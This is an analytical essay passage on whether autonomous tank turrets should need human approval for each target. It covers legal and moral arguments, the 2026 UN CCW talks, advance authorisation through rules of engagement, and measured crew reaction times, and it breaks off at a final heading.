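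In Engagement 65, the Abrams exercise with four targets, the same turret could engage the personnel carrier and the two tanks automatically but not the troops at 400 metres. General Murray's position was stricter because it would also require a human decision for the vehicles if they had crews.

Treating people and vehicles differently makes legal sense. A soldier on foot can go from lawful target to protected person by raising both hands, and a machine would have to recognize the gesture as surrender. A tank's status usually changes more slowly. The distinction is harder to defend morally, because a gunner inside a tank is as much a person as a rifleman beside it.

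### Responsibility and the dignity of the dead

The moral argument also applies to people inside vehicles. Its best-known statement comes from Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Heller quotes him at length in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* before disagreeing with him. Heyns thought that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of using force, and that on each occasion "a human being should decide afresh whether to cross that threshold". He said this held even if the machine was more accurate than a person.

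That is very close to the strict rule, and it doesn't depend on how good the gunnery software is. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, whom Heller also quotes, say human dignity requires, at a minimum, that people make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, objects that autonomous weapons reduce people to "data points".

One argument for requiring human approval of each target is that one person is then responsible for each decision and can be asked to explain it. If a tank destroys a friendly vehicle today, investigators can ask the commander what was visible in the sight and why it looked hostile. If an autonomous turret did it, they would have to divide the blame among the officer who switched it on, the officials who approved it and the engineers who built it.

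But this can be unfair to that person. A commander who had half a second to reject the wrong box might take the blame for a mistake engineers made years earlier. Responsibility is a good reason for human approval only if the person also has the time and information that Schwarz describes.

According to the argument from dignity, an enemy gunner killed by a machine is wronged even if the killing is lawful, because nobody considered that particular life before the machine ended it.

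Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen who advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, thinks this misdescribes the machine. An autonomous weapon carries out rules that people gave it and doesn't "decide" to kill as a soldier does. When it kills someone, the human who decided to kill is whoever determined which kinds of people and objects it would attack. Heller also thinks the critics have a romantic picture of war, in which most killing happens face to face.

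He is right about that in the case of tanks. McMaster's gunner at 73 Easting was shooting at distant vehicles through a sandstorm, and is unlikely to have spent the few seconds between his first two shots reflecting on the value of a human life. If dignity requires such reflection, ordinary tank warfare violates it as badly as a robot would.

A defender of human decisions could set a lower standard, requiring only that someone who knows there are people in the vehicle choose to shoot at it and accept responsibility. McMaster's gunner could meet that standard. The official who approves a list of target types also knows that people will die, but makes the choice long before the encounter and doesn't know that this crew exists. Heyns rules out relying on that earlier choice when he uses the word "afresh". Heller thinks the earlier choice is human enough, and gunnery data can't settle their disagreement.

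### Are people any good at this?

Heller argues more broadly that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably turns thought into action. He draws on decades of psychological research to argue that biases, negative emotions and physical limits badly distort people's decisions, particularly in danger and uncertainty. He thinks that as sensors and AI improve, autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than human soldiers ever have.

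He also says that the law requires much less human understanding than critics suppose. Tanks are a good example, because recognising a vehicle that is military by nature takes little insight into anyone's intentions. He rejects the argument from compassion too, saying that the law doesn't depend on it and that stress and anger do more harm in combat than compassion does good. He would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", under which people would exercise their judgement when approving the weapon.

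Conditions inside a tank in battle fit his argument fairly well, because a tired crew in danger sees its surroundings through narrow sights and has a few seconds to make sense of them.

One reply is that this is a forecast, and a rule for today's tanks has to deal with today's software. A better reply, because it would survive some progress in AI, is that human approval does not replace the machine's judgement with a person's. It adds a second check. Suppose that a share *m* of the targets the software proposes are wrong, and that the person approves a share *h* of those wrong proposals. The share of all proposals that end in a shot at a wrong target is then

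$$m \times h$$

If four in a hundred proposed shots are wrong and the commander catches two, two wrong shots remain instead of four. A flawed human check can still be worth having, provided delays and mistaken refusals don't prevent too many good shots.

How much the check prevents depends on *h*. If a commander accepts whatever the software suggests, *h* is 1 and the check prevents nothing. Schwarz's argument gives a reason to expect a high *h* when time is short. The experiments on automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily, test whether that happens.

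Heller's research on human weakness also applies to the people who write target rules and certify weapons. They work in offices rather than under fire, which must help. But a gunner's mistake usually affects one engagement, while a mistake in the software could recur in every tank that carries it.

Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that, by reducing casualties, they may make it easier for democracies to go to war. He adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. Requiring a person to approve each target would do little about this, because a commander at a safe distance could approve every shot an uncrewed tank fired.

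### Where the UN talks stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that the parties agreed in September on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts developed these elements over three years of work on a text that could become the basis of new rules.

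Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the negotiated text's affirmation that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. The group, which campaigns for a treaty, also complained that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. The final version kept the legal argument for human control but dropped the reference to ethical considerations, along with references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

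The CCW's review conference, which had to decide what to do with this text, ended after four in the morning on 21 November. According to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings had already been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

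The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. They will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible, though the Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026.

The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". A month earlier, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, but a majority there can't override an objection in the CCW. Some observers therefore want to prepare a separate process. It could move faster, but the resulting treaty would bind the United States and Russia only if they joined. Three days after the conference, the ICRC's president took the case to the UN Security Council. In the title of the statement, *ICRC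 president*, Spoljaric (2026) rejects any weapon that puts the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

Even if the September text became binding, it probably wouldn't require a person to approve each enemy tank. The group's earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the group's last session, the chair said the final description depends on what a system can do. A turret with an automatic mode could therefore count as autonomous even when its crew had set it to manual.

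The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have identified and a class of targets from which the system chooses. A turret that chooses among all the T-72s it meets would count as autonomous, but one that attacks a particular column chosen by an officer might not. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon makes a similar distinction.

Governments already read the requirement for human control differently. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article on an international-law blog, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria said humans must always remain in control, while Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. Turkey had told the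 expert group that the text should not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said the text allows a weapon to act autonomously within mission parameters a human has authorised beforehand.

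## The case for authorising fire in advance through rules of engagement

Turkey's view that a weapon may act by itself within limits a person has approved beforehand sums up the third position on tank combat. Its supporters can accept that the first shot often decides a fight between tanks, and even that a crew sometimes has no time to think, but they hold that there is still room for a human decision. Before a vehicle appears in the sight, commanders have usually settled which army the crew may shoot at, where and from when, and how sure the crew must be of the target. On this view, these earlier choices are the human decision, and whoever pulls the trigger only applies it. Supporters can argue that a machine could apply it too, and that an army would keep human control without losing any first shots, because a decision made an hour before the fight doesn't delay firing.

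If authorising fire in advance works, it answers the argument from speed more completely than quick approval does, because even quick approval takes some time. However, it meets only the loose version of the rule, which requires human judgement somewhere in the process. Army manuals show that armies settle a great deal in advance, but it is much more doubtful that the decisions they leave to the crew are simple enough to hand to a machine.

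### What commanders settle before a target appears

The outermost layer is the rules of engagement, which allow an American crew to fire for two reasons. One is self-defence, against a hostile act (an attack) or hostile intent (the threat of an imminent one). According to *Battle Command*, a chapter of an older US Army manual for tank and mechanised infantry companies, the rules always recognise a soldier's right of self-defence. To use that right, someone has to interpret another crew's behaviour. A neutral army's tank parked beside a road is not a target, but it may become one if its gun starts to swing towards an American Abrams. The Abrams crew then has to judge whether the other gunner means to shoot or is only looking.

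The other reason is that a senior authority has declared a whole force hostile. Crews may then fire at its troops and vehicles without waiting for a threat, unless the people they are firing at are hors de combat. Arkansas Tech University's *Leadership Card*, a training aid for American cadets, starts its rules of engagement with such a declaration against an invented enemy. The crew still has to work out whose vehicle it is looking at, but no longer what the people inside intend. Advance authorisation depends heavily on rules of this kind, because a government can name the enemy army weeks before a battle but can't know in advance what an unidentified vehicle's turret movement will mean.

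Many operational rules of engagement are classified because an enemy who knew exactly when crews may fire could exploit it. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) explains that civilians also struggle to get documents on how armed forces choose targets. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, gained access to such documents and spoke to more than fifty practitioners. Most people who argue about advance authorisation have had no such access, so they can't check how tight the limits in real orders are.

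The next layer, weapons control status, has three levels, which *Battle Command* defines as follows:

- *Hold*: fire only if the enemy fires at you or a superior orders it.
- *Tight*: fire only at what you have positively identified as enemy.
- *Free*: fire at anything you have not positively identified as friendly.

"Free" allows a crew to fire at a target that nobody can identify, such as a blurred hot shape at 2,500 metres, while "tight" does not. The commander chooses the level mainly by the risk of fratricide, and might order "hold" while friendly units pass through the line, then "free" once they have gone. "Free" lets crews use the full range of their guns, because they have trouble telling vehicles apart in battle beyond about 2,000 metres. The manual recommends "tight" as the default.

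The same three definitions appear in the U.S. Marine Corps' copy of *Employing Fires*, a chapter of the Army's 2007 infantry platoon manual. The Army has since replaced that manual with *ATP 3-21.8* (2024). It also reissued its tank platoon manual in 2025, according to the Army's *Forging the Thunderbolt's Foundation*. The gunnery branch still defined "free" the same way that year.

Direct-fire control measures tie these permissions to a piece of ground. An *engagement area* is a stretch of the enemy's likely route where the commander plans to concentrate the unit's fire. Each platoon gets a sector within it. Crews may not fire across a *restrictive fire line* without first coordinating with whoever is on the other side. A *trigger*, also known as engagement criteria, is a set of conditions for opening fire. The manual's example is three or more enemy combat vehicles crossing a given line,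 such as a road or stream.

A company commander can make an order to shoot conditional. A unit's fire command may end with "fire", "at my command" or "at phase line orange". The last of these is an order, given in advance, to shoot when the enemy reaches that line. Advance authorisation has therefore been ordinary American practice for decades, at least between officers and crews.

The innermost layer is the crew's fire command, which ends when the tank commander says "fire". The times below are rough, and in a hurried defence those in the three middle rows can shrink to minutes.

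| Layer | Who decides | How long before the shot | What the crew still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Governments and senior commanders | Days to months | Whose vehicle this is, or whether its crew is about to attack |
| Weapons control status | Company or platoon commander | Minutes to hours | Whether it is sure enough |
| Engagement area, sectors, fire lines | Company commander | About an hour or more | Whether the target is inside them |
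| Trigger | Company or platoon commander | Minutes to hours | Whether the conditions have come about |
| Crew fire command | Tank commander | About a second | Whether the gunner has a reason not to shoot |

A leader who authorises fire in advance gives up some control over it. According to *Employing Fires*, leaders have the surest control over their subordinates' fire when they keep the authority to themselves, and give them the most freedom when they issue rules and conditions instead. The tank manual leans towards freedom, advising commanders to plan so that they have to intervene as little as possible, because "some loss of precision is better than inactivity". The Army applied this argument from speed to captains with radios long before anyone applied it to software.

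### "Weapons free", but identify the threat first

A prompt used on the gunnery range is a small example of permission to fire given in advance. The U.S. Army's *TC 3-20.31-120, Gunnery* (2025), a September article by the gunnery branch, goes through the prompt, which staff in the range tower read to a crew before Engagement 65, the exercise with four targets. Units may write their own prompts, but this one shows what the branch expects.

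The tower first tells the crew where to move and which round to have ready. When the tank is set, its commander announces "REDCON ONE". From then on, in the branch's phrase, the crew "owns the engagement", unless the engine or thermal sight fails through no fault of the crew. The tower then acts as a senior leader giving a fire command. It calls the tank, describes the targets in order of priority, adds "most dangerous first", and names a landmark to look towards. It reminds the tank commander to positively identify the threat before giving the command of execution. It then announces "weapons free" and tells the crew to report when the sector is clear, which reminds them to check their work. The targets don't appear immediately, so the commander has a little time to take this in.

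A crew under both "weapons free" and the instruction to identify the threat may fire only at what the commander has identified as a threat. "Weapons free" alone allows fire at anything the crew has not identified as friendly, which includes every identified threat, so the instruction narrows the permission. The two can seem contradictory when, for example, two shapes appear and the crew can see that one is an enemy tank but can't make out the other. "Weapons free" alone would allow a shot at both, but the instruction allows a shot only at the enemy tank.

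"Weapons free" and the identification control do different jobs. "Weapons free" is the execution element of the tower's command, as "fire" is in the crew's own, and it lets the crew start shooting without calling back for permission. The identification control states what the tank commander must do before firing on a particular target. The gunnery branch treats both as protection against fratricide. The identification control also keeps the range safe, and the branch insists that this control is more than "phrases to say". "Weapons free" protects friendly troops less, but even under the loosest status a crew may not shoot at a vehicle it knows to be friendly.

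"Weapons tight" would have meant nearly the same in two words. The instructions are probably separate because leaders change the status as the situation changes, whereas the commander's check should be a habit under any status. The prompt's "most dangerous first" guidance matters less, because examiners don't penalise a crew for ignoring it, though the crew will probably score a worse time.

People who favour advance authorisation can point out that a tank crew on the range has permission to fire before it can see any targets. But even after giving that permission, and even though every target is a dummy, the Army wants a person to look before firing. Infantry doctrine in *Employing Fires* has the same check, with a leader confirming once more that the target is hostile before ordering the shot. Because armies both authorise in advance and check before firing, their practice is poor evidence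 that they could do without the check.

### A company in a valley

An invented battle shows what the check is for. A company of fourteen Abrams tanks holds a ridge at the western end of a valley. The captain in command expects an enemy brigade with T-72s to come up the valley before dawn. A stream crosses the valley floor 2,000 metres from the ridge. About an hour before the enemy is due, she gives her orders:

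- The enemy army is a declared hostile force. Her superiors settled this weeks ago, and she passes it on.
- The engagement area runs from the stream to the foot of the ridge.
- The company opens fire when three or more enemy combat vehicles have crossed the stream. A single scout car isn't worth giving away the position of fourteen tanks.
- The status is weapons tight.
- Each platoon has a sector, and crews shoot at tanks first and personnel carriers second.
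- Nobody fires past a line along the northern slope, where her own infantry have dug in.

The company commander has already decided who the enemy is, where and when to open fire, how sure crews must be of a target, and what to hit first. If the company then destroys a column of T-72s, it seems reasonable to say that a human made that decision before any gunner fired.

At 5:40 three hot shapes cross the stream. The gunner and commander of one tank have to judge whether the shapes are vehicles, whether they belong to the enemy, and whether all three are combat vehicles, because ambulances and recovery vehicles don't count towards the trigger. They should notice if another crew has already destroyed the tank they're aiming at, if civilians are near it, or if its crew is surrendering. They also have to judge whether the captain's orders still make sense, although no order lists this as a task.

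This morning the shapes are T-72s, but they belong to an allied battalion that uses the same model. The enemy cut the battalion off overnight, and its radios are dead. Its tanks are driving towards the ridge with their guns pointing backwards at whatever is chasing them. Nobody on the ridge knew this when the captain gave her orders, and she still doesn't know.

A gunner who notices the guns has good reason to wait. Under weapons tight, he may not fire until he is sure the tanks are the enemy's, and seeing three tanks flee from the enemy gives him reason to doubt it. He tells his commander, who calls the captain. But he might not notice the guns, because he is tired and has been waiting all night for T-72s.

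If software takes the gunner's place, some of the captain's orders transfer very well once they are in a form it can use. The software can measure whether a vehicle has crossed the stream, count to three, and stay inside its sector, probably more reliably than a frightened nineteen-year-old. If the turrets share data, they can avoid wasting two rounds on one tank. These decisions are still the captain's, because the software does what she asked.

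"Positively identified as enemy" translates poorly into software, where it becomes something like "resembles a T-72, with a score above 0.9". Somebody chose 0.9, perhaps an engineer or a test officer several years ago, and the captain may not know the number. A person did make this judgement, but without having seen the valley. Nobody has made a judgement about how to recognise an ambulance or a surrendering crew unless someone thought to build in a test for it.

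Nobody is responsible for judging whether the orders still make sense. The captain made her judgement an hour ago, and the engineer has never heard of this valley. The three allied tanks pass all the software's tests, which cover vehicle type, position relative to the line and number of vehicles, so it opens fire and kills the crews.

The captain could have added a condition to spare tanks with their guns pointed to the rear, and still could. But an enemy who found out would then drive up the valley with his guns reversed. Engineers and commanders can close any gap once they think of it, and the gunner covers some of the gaps they miss.

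### Discretion and a fixed test

The difference is that a commander gives a soldier the reason for the mission as well as the conditions for firing. *Battle Command* makes the commander's intent, a short statement of what the unit has to achieve, compulsory in every order, so that subordinates can act sensibly when the original plan no longer applies. If the captain has told her crews to stop the enemy brigade from reaching a bridge, the gunner can work out that shooting allied tanks doesn't help. He can also ask questions and refuse a plainly unlawful order. The manual also warns commanders that they'll have to keep making decisions once the battle begins, whatever they prepared.

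Software like that in the example receives only the conditions. These may be complicated, and the software may have learned them from millions of images, but in the valley they work as a fixed test. The software treats two vehicles with the same score the same way, whatever else is happening around them.

A fixed test has advantages. Discretion lets a gunner spare the allied tanks, but it also lets him shoot at friendly forces out of fear, or panic and give the company away by firing at the first scout car. Software set to fire at a count of three waits until the count is reached. The captain could also rehearse with the software beforehand and learn how it responds to a particular vehicle at a particular range. She can't test a person's nerves nearly as well. Heller's doubts about the soldier critics imagine also apply here.

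However, a mistake in the test affects all fourteen tanks at once. Fourteen gunners could all make the same mistake, especially since one shot tends to start the others firing, but only one of them needs to say on the radio that something looks wrong.

Crews already apply one fixed test, using a combat identification system carried by some vehicles. The system sends an electronic signal that a friendly vehicle should answer. Under weapons free, according to *Battle Command*, a leader may fire at an unknown target that gives no friendly response. The allied tanks in the valley would have given none because their equipment was dead. A leader can consider why there was no answer before firing, but an automatic turret would do so only if instructed to.

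Engineers might narrow the difference by building a turret whose software accounts for the captain's intent as well as her conditions, and holds fire when the two conflict. This would help the allied crews, but it would weaken the argument for advance authorisation. That argument is that the captain has already decided and the machine only applies her decision, but she decides less as the machine gains freedom to depart from her conditions.

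### Approving a target before take-off

The best evidence for advance authorisation comes from air forces. In Ekelhof's account, NATO's targeting process has six phases. Before it starts, the alliance's governing council approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences. A joint force commander then turns the political aims into military tasks. Staff develop individual targets, check the intelligence and the law, and present the targets to a board, where the commander approves, rejects or suspends each one. Specialists choose a suitable weapon and estimate the harm to civilians, and the commander assigns the target to a unit. The attack does not take place until the fifth phase, and the sixth is an assessment of the result. Analysing a single enemy system can take months.

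Ekelhof's post on an ICRC blog, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), follows one mission through this process. An F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain, with satellite-guided bombs. The pilot gets a package with the compound's coordinates, the estimated harm to civilians and a recommended weapon. The pilot then flies to within range and presses the release when the computer suggests it, without ever seeing the compound or doing any legal analysis. Ekelhof concludes that it makes little sense to look for human control in the moment the pilot presses the release. Many people share the control, and most finished their work before take-off, an arrangement she calls "distributed control".

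Other writers reach similar conclusions about autonomous weapons. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that states could lawfully use weapons that need no direct human input in many situations, if they follow a targeting process like NATO's and people still decide when and how to use the weapon in the conditions at the time. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* argues that commanders exercise control by deciding to use the weapon for a particular operation. It doubts the value of making an operator authorise each attack, since that loses the speed of autonomy.

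Article 36, a British campaign group, disagrees, arguing that a person who presses a button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, does not really exercise human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with making meaningful human control over *individual attacks* a central demand in the debate.

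Ekelhof is right that the pilot's button is a poor place to look for the decision, but her F-16 example helps the case of the captain in the valley less than it seems to. In that mission, people studied and approved a particular compound hours or days before the strike. They knew what they were approving, and a compound stays where it is. The captain authorised fire at tanks she had never seen, based on a description. The mission shows that a person can approve a known target long before the shot, but not that a person can approve a target without knowing that it exists.

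Ekelhof herself limits the comparison. She leaves self-defence out of her article, including the automatic systems that shoot down missiles, because nobody runs an elaborate targeting process while under attack. Two tanks that meet by surprise are much closer to that than to a planned air strike. Tank crews mostly react to events from the start, and she also warns that NATO would mostly be doing the same once it ran out of prepared targets, which could happen within the first days or weeks of a war.

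### How long a permission stays good

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) makes the most direct case for deciding early. He argues that a person can keep meaningful control of a weapon that nobody can guide or stop during use, by limiting beforehand where it goes and what it may attack. He compares it to a thermostat. Someone who sets an office to 72 degrees controls the temperature, even though the thermostat turns the heating and cooling on and off. In a harder version, a smart thermostat keeps adjusting the room to suit its owner, who can change the setting only early in the morning. The owner forgets about a colleague with a medical condition who is coming to a meeting. The thermostat cools the room because the owner is wearing a thick sweater, and the colleague may fall ill. Wood maintains that the thermostat was under control throughout, and that the owner was at fault for not thinking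 of the colleague.

He calls systems like this "will-extending" because they carry out what their user wants, and contrasts them with "will-offloading" systems. By this standard, a turret that fires at T-72s past the stream probably extends the captain's will. If she only told it to defend the valley, she would have left much of the choice to the turret.

This account of responsibility is quite persuasive, since it stops officers from blaming the machine for their own bad plans. But the forgetful colleague in Wood's story knew about the meeting, while the captain could not have known about the allied tanks when she gave her orders. Her setting was reasonable even though it led to the deaths of the wrong people, and it is hard to say what she should have thought of.

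The defenders' answer is to keep the permission so narrow that there is little time or room for surprises. They would limit it to a small area, a short period and a few target types, much as the ICRC recommends, and make sure that someone can call it off. A little arithmetic shows why the period matters. Suppose that events which would make the captain's orders wrong happen at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that at least one has happened after *t* hours is

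$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

If such an event happens once every ten hours on average, the chance of at least one is about 2.5% after fifteen minutes, 10% after an hour and 45% after six hours. The rate is made up, and the real one would be much higher in a fast retreat than on a quiet front. Not every such event would lead to a wrong shot. But a permission that is safe enough for fifteen minutes may be too dangerous to leave in place all night. A smaller area also reduces the chance, because fewer vehicles can wander into it, which lowers λ.

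Recalling the permission is a weaker protection. It works if the captain learns of the problem before the trigger condition is met and her message then reaches the tanks in time. In the valley, the first clue is the direction of the guns, and the fourteen automatic turrets may fire within seconds of the third tank crossing the stream. An expiry time is more dependable because it doesn't require new information or a working radio. If the permission lapses every fifteen minutes unless the captain renews it, the turrets can't keep firing automatically when a jammed radio blocks the renewal. A crew could then take over by hand, but an uncrewed tank would be left unable to fire, possibly in the middle of a battle, so its owners would be tempted to set a long expiry.

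A commander can narrow the permission until it covers only one vehicle or a few that someone has seen. Suppose the captain has a scout or a camera forward of the stream. Someone identifies three approaching tanks as the enemy's and authorises fire at those three as soon as they cross. A turret that could keep track of them would then need no further approval. This adds no delay to the first shot and satisfies even the strict rule, because a person has approved each target, perhaps only two minutes earlier.

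This would have suited most of the defenders in Hardison's engagements, who watched the attackers drive into view, but it would not have helped the five Shermans and three Panthers that met unexpectedly at 700 yards. Nobody was watching the approach, so a commander who wanted the gun to fire without waiting for a person would have had to authorise fire in advance on any Panther in the area, and trust that every vehicle matching the description was an enemy.

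## How long the human decision takes and what a delay costs

Requiring a human decision on each target could do the most harm in fights like that one, where two sides meet without warning. The harm depends on how many seconds the decision adds before the gun fires and what the enemy can do in that time. The US Army has timed tank crews for decades, and psychologists have timed simple decisions for well over a century. But nobody seems to have timed a tank commander's decision to fire by itself, so any figure for it is an estimate.

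### Fifty-seven seconds for four targets

To pass a four-target exercise in the new Abrams manual, a crew has to kill all four targets in under 57 seconds from a defensive position, or under 59 seconds in an attack. The defensive example is Engagement 65, which has targets 400 to 2,200 metres away.

The U.S. Army's gunnery branch compares these limits with a similar exercise from 1998, which gave the crew 52 seconds. Today's method would allow just under 55 seconds for the same targets. Most of the vehicles were closer in 1998, and the branch allows more time for distant targets. The old exercise was also more forgiving because a crew could pass by killing three of the four targets in 42 seconds.

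Fifty-seven seconds is about 14 seconds a target. Figures from an earlier trial of the new exercises, at Fort Stewart in Georgia, are higher. Steve Krivitsky, the head of the gunnery branch, told Task & Purpose that crews had an average of 31 seconds to defeat a single target under the standards of the time, and that they would have 75 seconds rather than two minutes to defeat four.

Two minutes is roughly four times 31 seconds, but the crew gets less than that because several targets are in view at once and their 31-second periods overlap. Both numbers seem to be time limits rather than measurements of how fast crews shoot. The Army may have tightened the limit after the trial, or Krivitsky may have counted how long the targets stayed up, which would be longer than the time a crew has to kill them.

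The measured time also depends on when the clock starts. According to *Design of a Threat-Based Gunnery Performance Test* (Hoffman, Fotouhi and colleagues, 1990), examiners started timing when the targets appeared if the tank was attacking, and when it moved up from behind cover to a position where it could fire if it was defending. By then the defending crew had already found the targets, given the fire command, set the switches and roughly aimed the gun. If examiners still do this, the 57 seconds leave out most of the commander's thinking about the first target.

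The Army chose limits like these by estimating how quickly an enemy would hit the tank. Under the method that Hoffman and colleagues describe, analysts modelled the chance that an enemy vehicle would have scored a hit by each second after the tank came into view. They then divided the hits a crew could expect to score by the hits it could expect to take. With a single target, if *S* is the chance that the crew survives long enough to kill it, the ratio is

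$$\frac{S}{1-S}$$

The pass mark was five-to-one odds of survival (83%) in defence and three-to-one (75%) in an attack. A passing time therefore reflects what the Army believed about enemy gunnery as much as what its own crews could do.

This method makes early delays look very harmful. In a worked example with invented enemy figures, a crew that hits its first target after two seconds has a 98% chance of having survived that long, compared with 93% after four seconds. For a crew facing one target, those chances would give ratios of 49 to one and about 13 to one. The ratio falls by almost three-quarters while the chance of survival falls by five percentage points, because the method divides by the chance of not surviving, which is very small. The fall in the chance of survival is a better guide to the harm done by the two-second delay.

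### Nine seconds to the first shot

Field trials show how long crews took without a time limit. In *HELAST I*, Eckles, Garry and Mullen (1973) staged 20 mock attacks on defending M60A1s, the American tank before the Abrams, in the desert at Yakima, Washington. Three to five tanks waited in hasty positions while a platoon or company drove at them from at least 3,000 metres away. The defenders pulled the trigger without firing, a camera on each gun filmed the aim, and an observer logged the steps of each engagement.

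| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Start of the fire command to the gunner finding the target | 2.2 seconds |
| Gunner finding the target to the first shot | 6.6 to 7.1 seconds |
| Each further shot | 7.4 to 7.9 seconds |

The first shot came about nine seconds after the commander started giving the order. That excludes the decision to engage, which the commander made before speaking. Each crew had only a commander and a gunner, so the observer in the tank called "up" in place of a loader. The observers logged that call, the gunner's warning that the shot was on its way, and the trigger pull, but not the word "fire". Any time the commander spent on a last check falls within the seven seconds before the shot and can't be separated from aiming, ranging and waiting for the observer's "up".

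The trial also measured how long targets stayed in view. Eckles and colleagues estimated that 95% of the attackers' appearances lasted ten seconds or more, long enough for a first shot. Once in view, targets disappeared at a rate of at least 10% every ten seconds. Of the targets that gunners had found, 86% were still visible 16 seconds after the alert, and 78% after 25 seconds.

At that rate, a crew that takes one more second loses about one target in a hundred. The penalty is small, but conditions at Yakima unusually favored the defenders. No vegetation was taller than 18 inches, the air was clear, and some crews tracked hidden tanks by their exhaust plumes and had their guns ready when the tanks emerged. Targets would disappear sooner in woods or a town. The trial also counted only the defenders' lost chances to fire, because the results did not include the attackers' fire.

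Live firing from the same decade gave similar times. Earl (1978), in *Tank Gunnery Analysis for Developing a Tank Crew Training Data Base*, collected the scores of 15 American tank battalions, eight in Europe and seven at home, covering about 6,000 first rounds. Crews could fire with a preset range, a method known as battlesight, or measure the range first, which Earl calls precision. These are the average times to the first shot at a stationary target:

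| | Europe, day | Europe, night | United States, day | United States, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battlesight | 7.6 s | 10.8 s | 9.5 s | 11.6 s |
| Precision | 14.3 s | 15.4 s | 19.0 s | 23.9 s |

The European figures are probably more reliable. Earl doubted the scoring at home, where crews supposedly hit almost as well at very long range as at short range.

By day, the precision method took seven to nine seconds longer. A laser now measures the range almost instantly, so today's crews should save most of that time without removing any human decision about the target.

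Earl also checked whether slower crews shot better. Only 13 of the 95 correlations he calculated between firing time and accuracy were statistically significant, and in 11 of those, slower shots were less accurate. Crews evidently gained no accuracy by taking longer than they needed to aim. But they knew that every target on the range was hostile, so these results can't show whether extra time would help a commander tell a friendly tank from an enemy one.

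Turning the turret can take longer than any of this. *MIL-T-62222(AT)*, an American tank specification, sets average times for laying the gun on a stationary target under power: 5 seconds if the gun starts about 22 degrees off, 8 seconds for a quarter turn and 13 seconds for a half turn. Laying on a moving target may take up to 3.5 seconds once the gun is pointing just behind it. A commander with a separate sight can study an enemy on the flank while the turret turns.

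### How fast a person can choose

The quickest response a person can make to a signal is to press a button when it appears, and psychologists call the delay *simple reaction time*. Francis Galton measured it in the nineteenth century at less than 0.19 seconds for young people, according to *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015). Later laboratories have reported longer times, partly because their computers added delays. Using equipment that avoided this problem, Woods and colleagues found an average of 0.238 seconds in adults aged 18 to 82, as reported in *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury*.

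People take slightly longer to react when they have to choose between responses. *The Reality of Myoelectric Prostheses*, a study of artificial hands that users control with their muscles, found that choosing added 0.045 to 0.1 seconds, which the researchers labelled "decision time". With the simple reaction time above, the total is about three-tenths of a second.

With more options, people slow down in a regular way known as Hick's law. In its usual modern form, the average reaction time is

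$$T = T_0 + b \log_2 N$$

where *N* is the number of equally likely options, *T*₀ is the time that seeing the signal and moving the hand take anyway, and *b* is the extra time for each doubling of the options. The data behind it go back to 1885. As *Information Theory and Cognition* recounts, Merkel had people rest their fingers on ten keys, one for each of the Arabic numerals 1 to 5 and the Roman numerals I to V, and lift the right finger when a numeral appeared. Hick later noticed that the times rose with the logarithm of the number of choices. His own formula used *N* + 1, because he counted "no signal" as another possibility.

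If *b* were 0.15 seconds, to take an illustrative value, choosing between two options would add 0.15 seconds to *T*₀, and choosing among eight would add 0.45. At the end of a fire command, the commander has only two options, to say "fire" or to keep quiet, so the law predicts a delay near the bottom of the range. Practice shortens it further, which is why tank crews drill their fire commands. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which well-trained people responded equally fast however many choices they had. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* notes that the effect seems to disappear in tasks that people have over-learned.

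The three-tenths of a second in these reaction experiments is a lower limit on the time a commander needs to decide to kill someone, and it assumes the commander already knows what the target is. In the experiments, a light or a numeral has one known meaning, and the person only has to respond. A commander looking at a hot shape in a thermal sight has to work out what it is first. That takes longer, and the time varies with the distance, the dust and how much of the vehicle is showing.

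The 2.2 seconds from Yakima is the closest figure to a recognition time in the field trials. In that time, the gunner heard where to look, moved the gun and found a vehicle that the commander had described. Everyone already knew it was a target. Recognising a vehicle that nobody has described could take less time if it is close and broadside on, since the gunner wouldn't have to listen or move the gun. It could take much longer if only the top of the turret is visible.

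### What approval adds

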